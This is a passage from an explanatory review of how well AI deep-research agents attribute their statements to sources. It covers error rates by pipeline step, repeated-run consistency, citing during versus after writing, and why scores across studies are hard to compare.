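| Copying snippets from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarising all the results of a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing a chapter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

These results are some of the best evidence on whether progress on short answers has carried over to long texts. Summarising one page is close to attributed question answering, because the model reads one source and writes what it supports. MS-Agent does this almost perfectly with GPT-5 nano, a very small model. Mistakes become common when a model has to combine several sources and keep track of which one supports each statement, a skill that short answers based on one passage don't test.

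The strength of the model matters too. AI-Q and MS-Agent use their strongest models as orchestrators, and most of the errors those models introduced involved citations. In MS-Agent, for example, some citations in the final report pointed to the system's internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit uses a small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every step, and 95% of the errors in its reports were invented content, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. The comparison isn't controlled, because no system ran with one model in every role and then with another.

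A trace of the errors in the finished reports attributed most of them to the orchestrator: 84.7% in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. These shares are probably too high, because the trace starts with the orchestrator and goes back a step only if the orchestrator handled its input correctly. When both the orchestrator and a researcher made a mistake, the trace attributes the error to the orchestrator. The method also agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

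The diagnosis led to two simple fixes for AI-Q, tested on 50 tasks. Giving the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher agents' notes raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7%, and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised them to 69.6% and 91.0%. The quality of the reports stayed the same. The standard errors are three to four points, so the gains in supported sentences could partly be chance. Still, using the snippets is a sensible change because it brings the model closer to the single-page task it already does well.

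### The same question, ten times

Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent an identical question about cybersecurity ten times on one day in April 2026. They compared each pair of reports by their Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of items in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

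The median overlap between reports was 0.12 for the names they mentioned, such as organisations and products, and just over 0.01 for the links. A typical report cited 79 pages, so two such reports had only one or two pages in common.

Because the overlap is low, someone who checks one report learns little about the sources of the next one, and small differences between agents are hard to trust if a benchmark runs each task only once. The citations can still be right, since different pages can support the same statement. The study covers one agent and one question, and the overlap would surely be higher on a subject with a few standard sources.

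### Before, during or after writing

A system can choose its evidence before it writes, cite as it writes, or add citations to a finished draft. In Bohnet and colleagues' experiments, choosing the evidence first (retrieve-then-read) beat finding it afterwards (post-hoc retrieval) by 10 points. The gap was 12 points when AutoAIS picked the best passage for each, so a better choice of passage doesn't close it. When a model answers from memory, a search may find no passage that supports the answer, and if the answer is wrong, none may exist.

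Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing sources while writing with adding citations afterwards, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B. They scored the citations against a reference list on coverage, the share of reference citations that appear in the response, and correctness, which combines precision and recall.

| Dataset | Coverage: during → after | Correctness: during → after |
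|---|---|---|
| ALCE (long answers) | 37% → 75% | 21% → 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% → 78% | 12% → 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% → 99% | 27% → 26% |
| FEVER (single claims) | 27% → 74% | 94% → 75% |

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing in most cases, and citing during writing when precision matters most. Their long-answer results favour adding citations afterwards, and their human annotators found somewhat fewer invented citations with that method (37% against 41%). Their FEVER scores are hard to reconcile with each other, though. If correctness is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a score of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%, but coverage is 27%, and the paper defines recall and coverage in nearly the same way.

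The study contradicts Bohnet and colleagues less than it seems to. Their post-hoc systems wrote an answer without seeing any source, whereas the strongest post-hoc method here retrieves evidence as it repeatedly drafts and checks. In both studies, good retrieval made a large difference. For models that cite while writing, adding retrieval raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77% and coverage on LongBench-Cite from 11% to 58%.

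A system can also combine these methods by writing from retrieved passages and then checking every citation, which is probably the best available choice for long reports. But no study here compares all three orders on the same long texts, so the 2022 ranking remains untested at that length.

### Can the scores be compared?

The results so far cover four years, and it is tempting to read them as a trend.

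| Study | One item | Do missing citations lower the score? | Judge | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohnet and colleagues, 2022 | A short answer with one passage | Every answer has a citation | People | 46–71% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | A sentence | Yes | People | 11–69% |
| Du and colleagues, 2025 | A statement with one link | No | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78–90% |
| Onweller and colleagues, 2026 | A sentence with one link | No | A language model | 24–77% |
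| *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, 2026 | A sentence that needs a citation | Yes | GPT-5 mini | 7–59% |

The rows measure different things, so the rise in the last column until 2025 and the sharp drop afterward don't necessarily show that attribution got better and then worse. In the same experiment, AI-Q's reports scored 64.5% or 87.6%, depending on whether the score counted sentences or citations.

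The choice matters even more when an agent rarely cites. *DREAM* (2026) gave a research agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 a citation score of 4.8 out of 100, mainly because it seldom tied a claim to a source. The same agent scored higher than two others on factual accuracy and writing. Onweller and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 54.2%, but their prompt demanded citations and they scored only what the model cited.

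Evaluators also have to decide which pages may support a claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) looked for support in everything a chatbot had found. Of the supported claims, 30 to 46% were supported by the citation attached to them. Many others were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the response, and some only by a search result that the response never cited. A check of attached citations alone would fail both of these groups, but a reader who opened every link would find support for the first.

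Evaluators must also decide how to count citations to pages that won't open. Suppose a report has 100 citations, 18 of them dead, and 66 of the remaining pages support their statements. The score is 66% if dead links count as failures and 80% if they are excluded. The judge's instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) handle this well, with one label for missing material and another for partial support. They also forbid the judge from counting a source found later as support for the original citation, so a true statement with a bad citation still fails.

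Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems, so the drop from factual to essay questions in 2023 and the jump in errors from one page to many in 2026 deserve more weight than any trend across the table. However, even a single study can score short and long texts differently. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) scores agents' short answers by whether they match a reference and their long reports by their citations. An agent could do well on the short answers and badly on the reports without being any worse at attribution in the reports, because the short answers weren't checked for sources.
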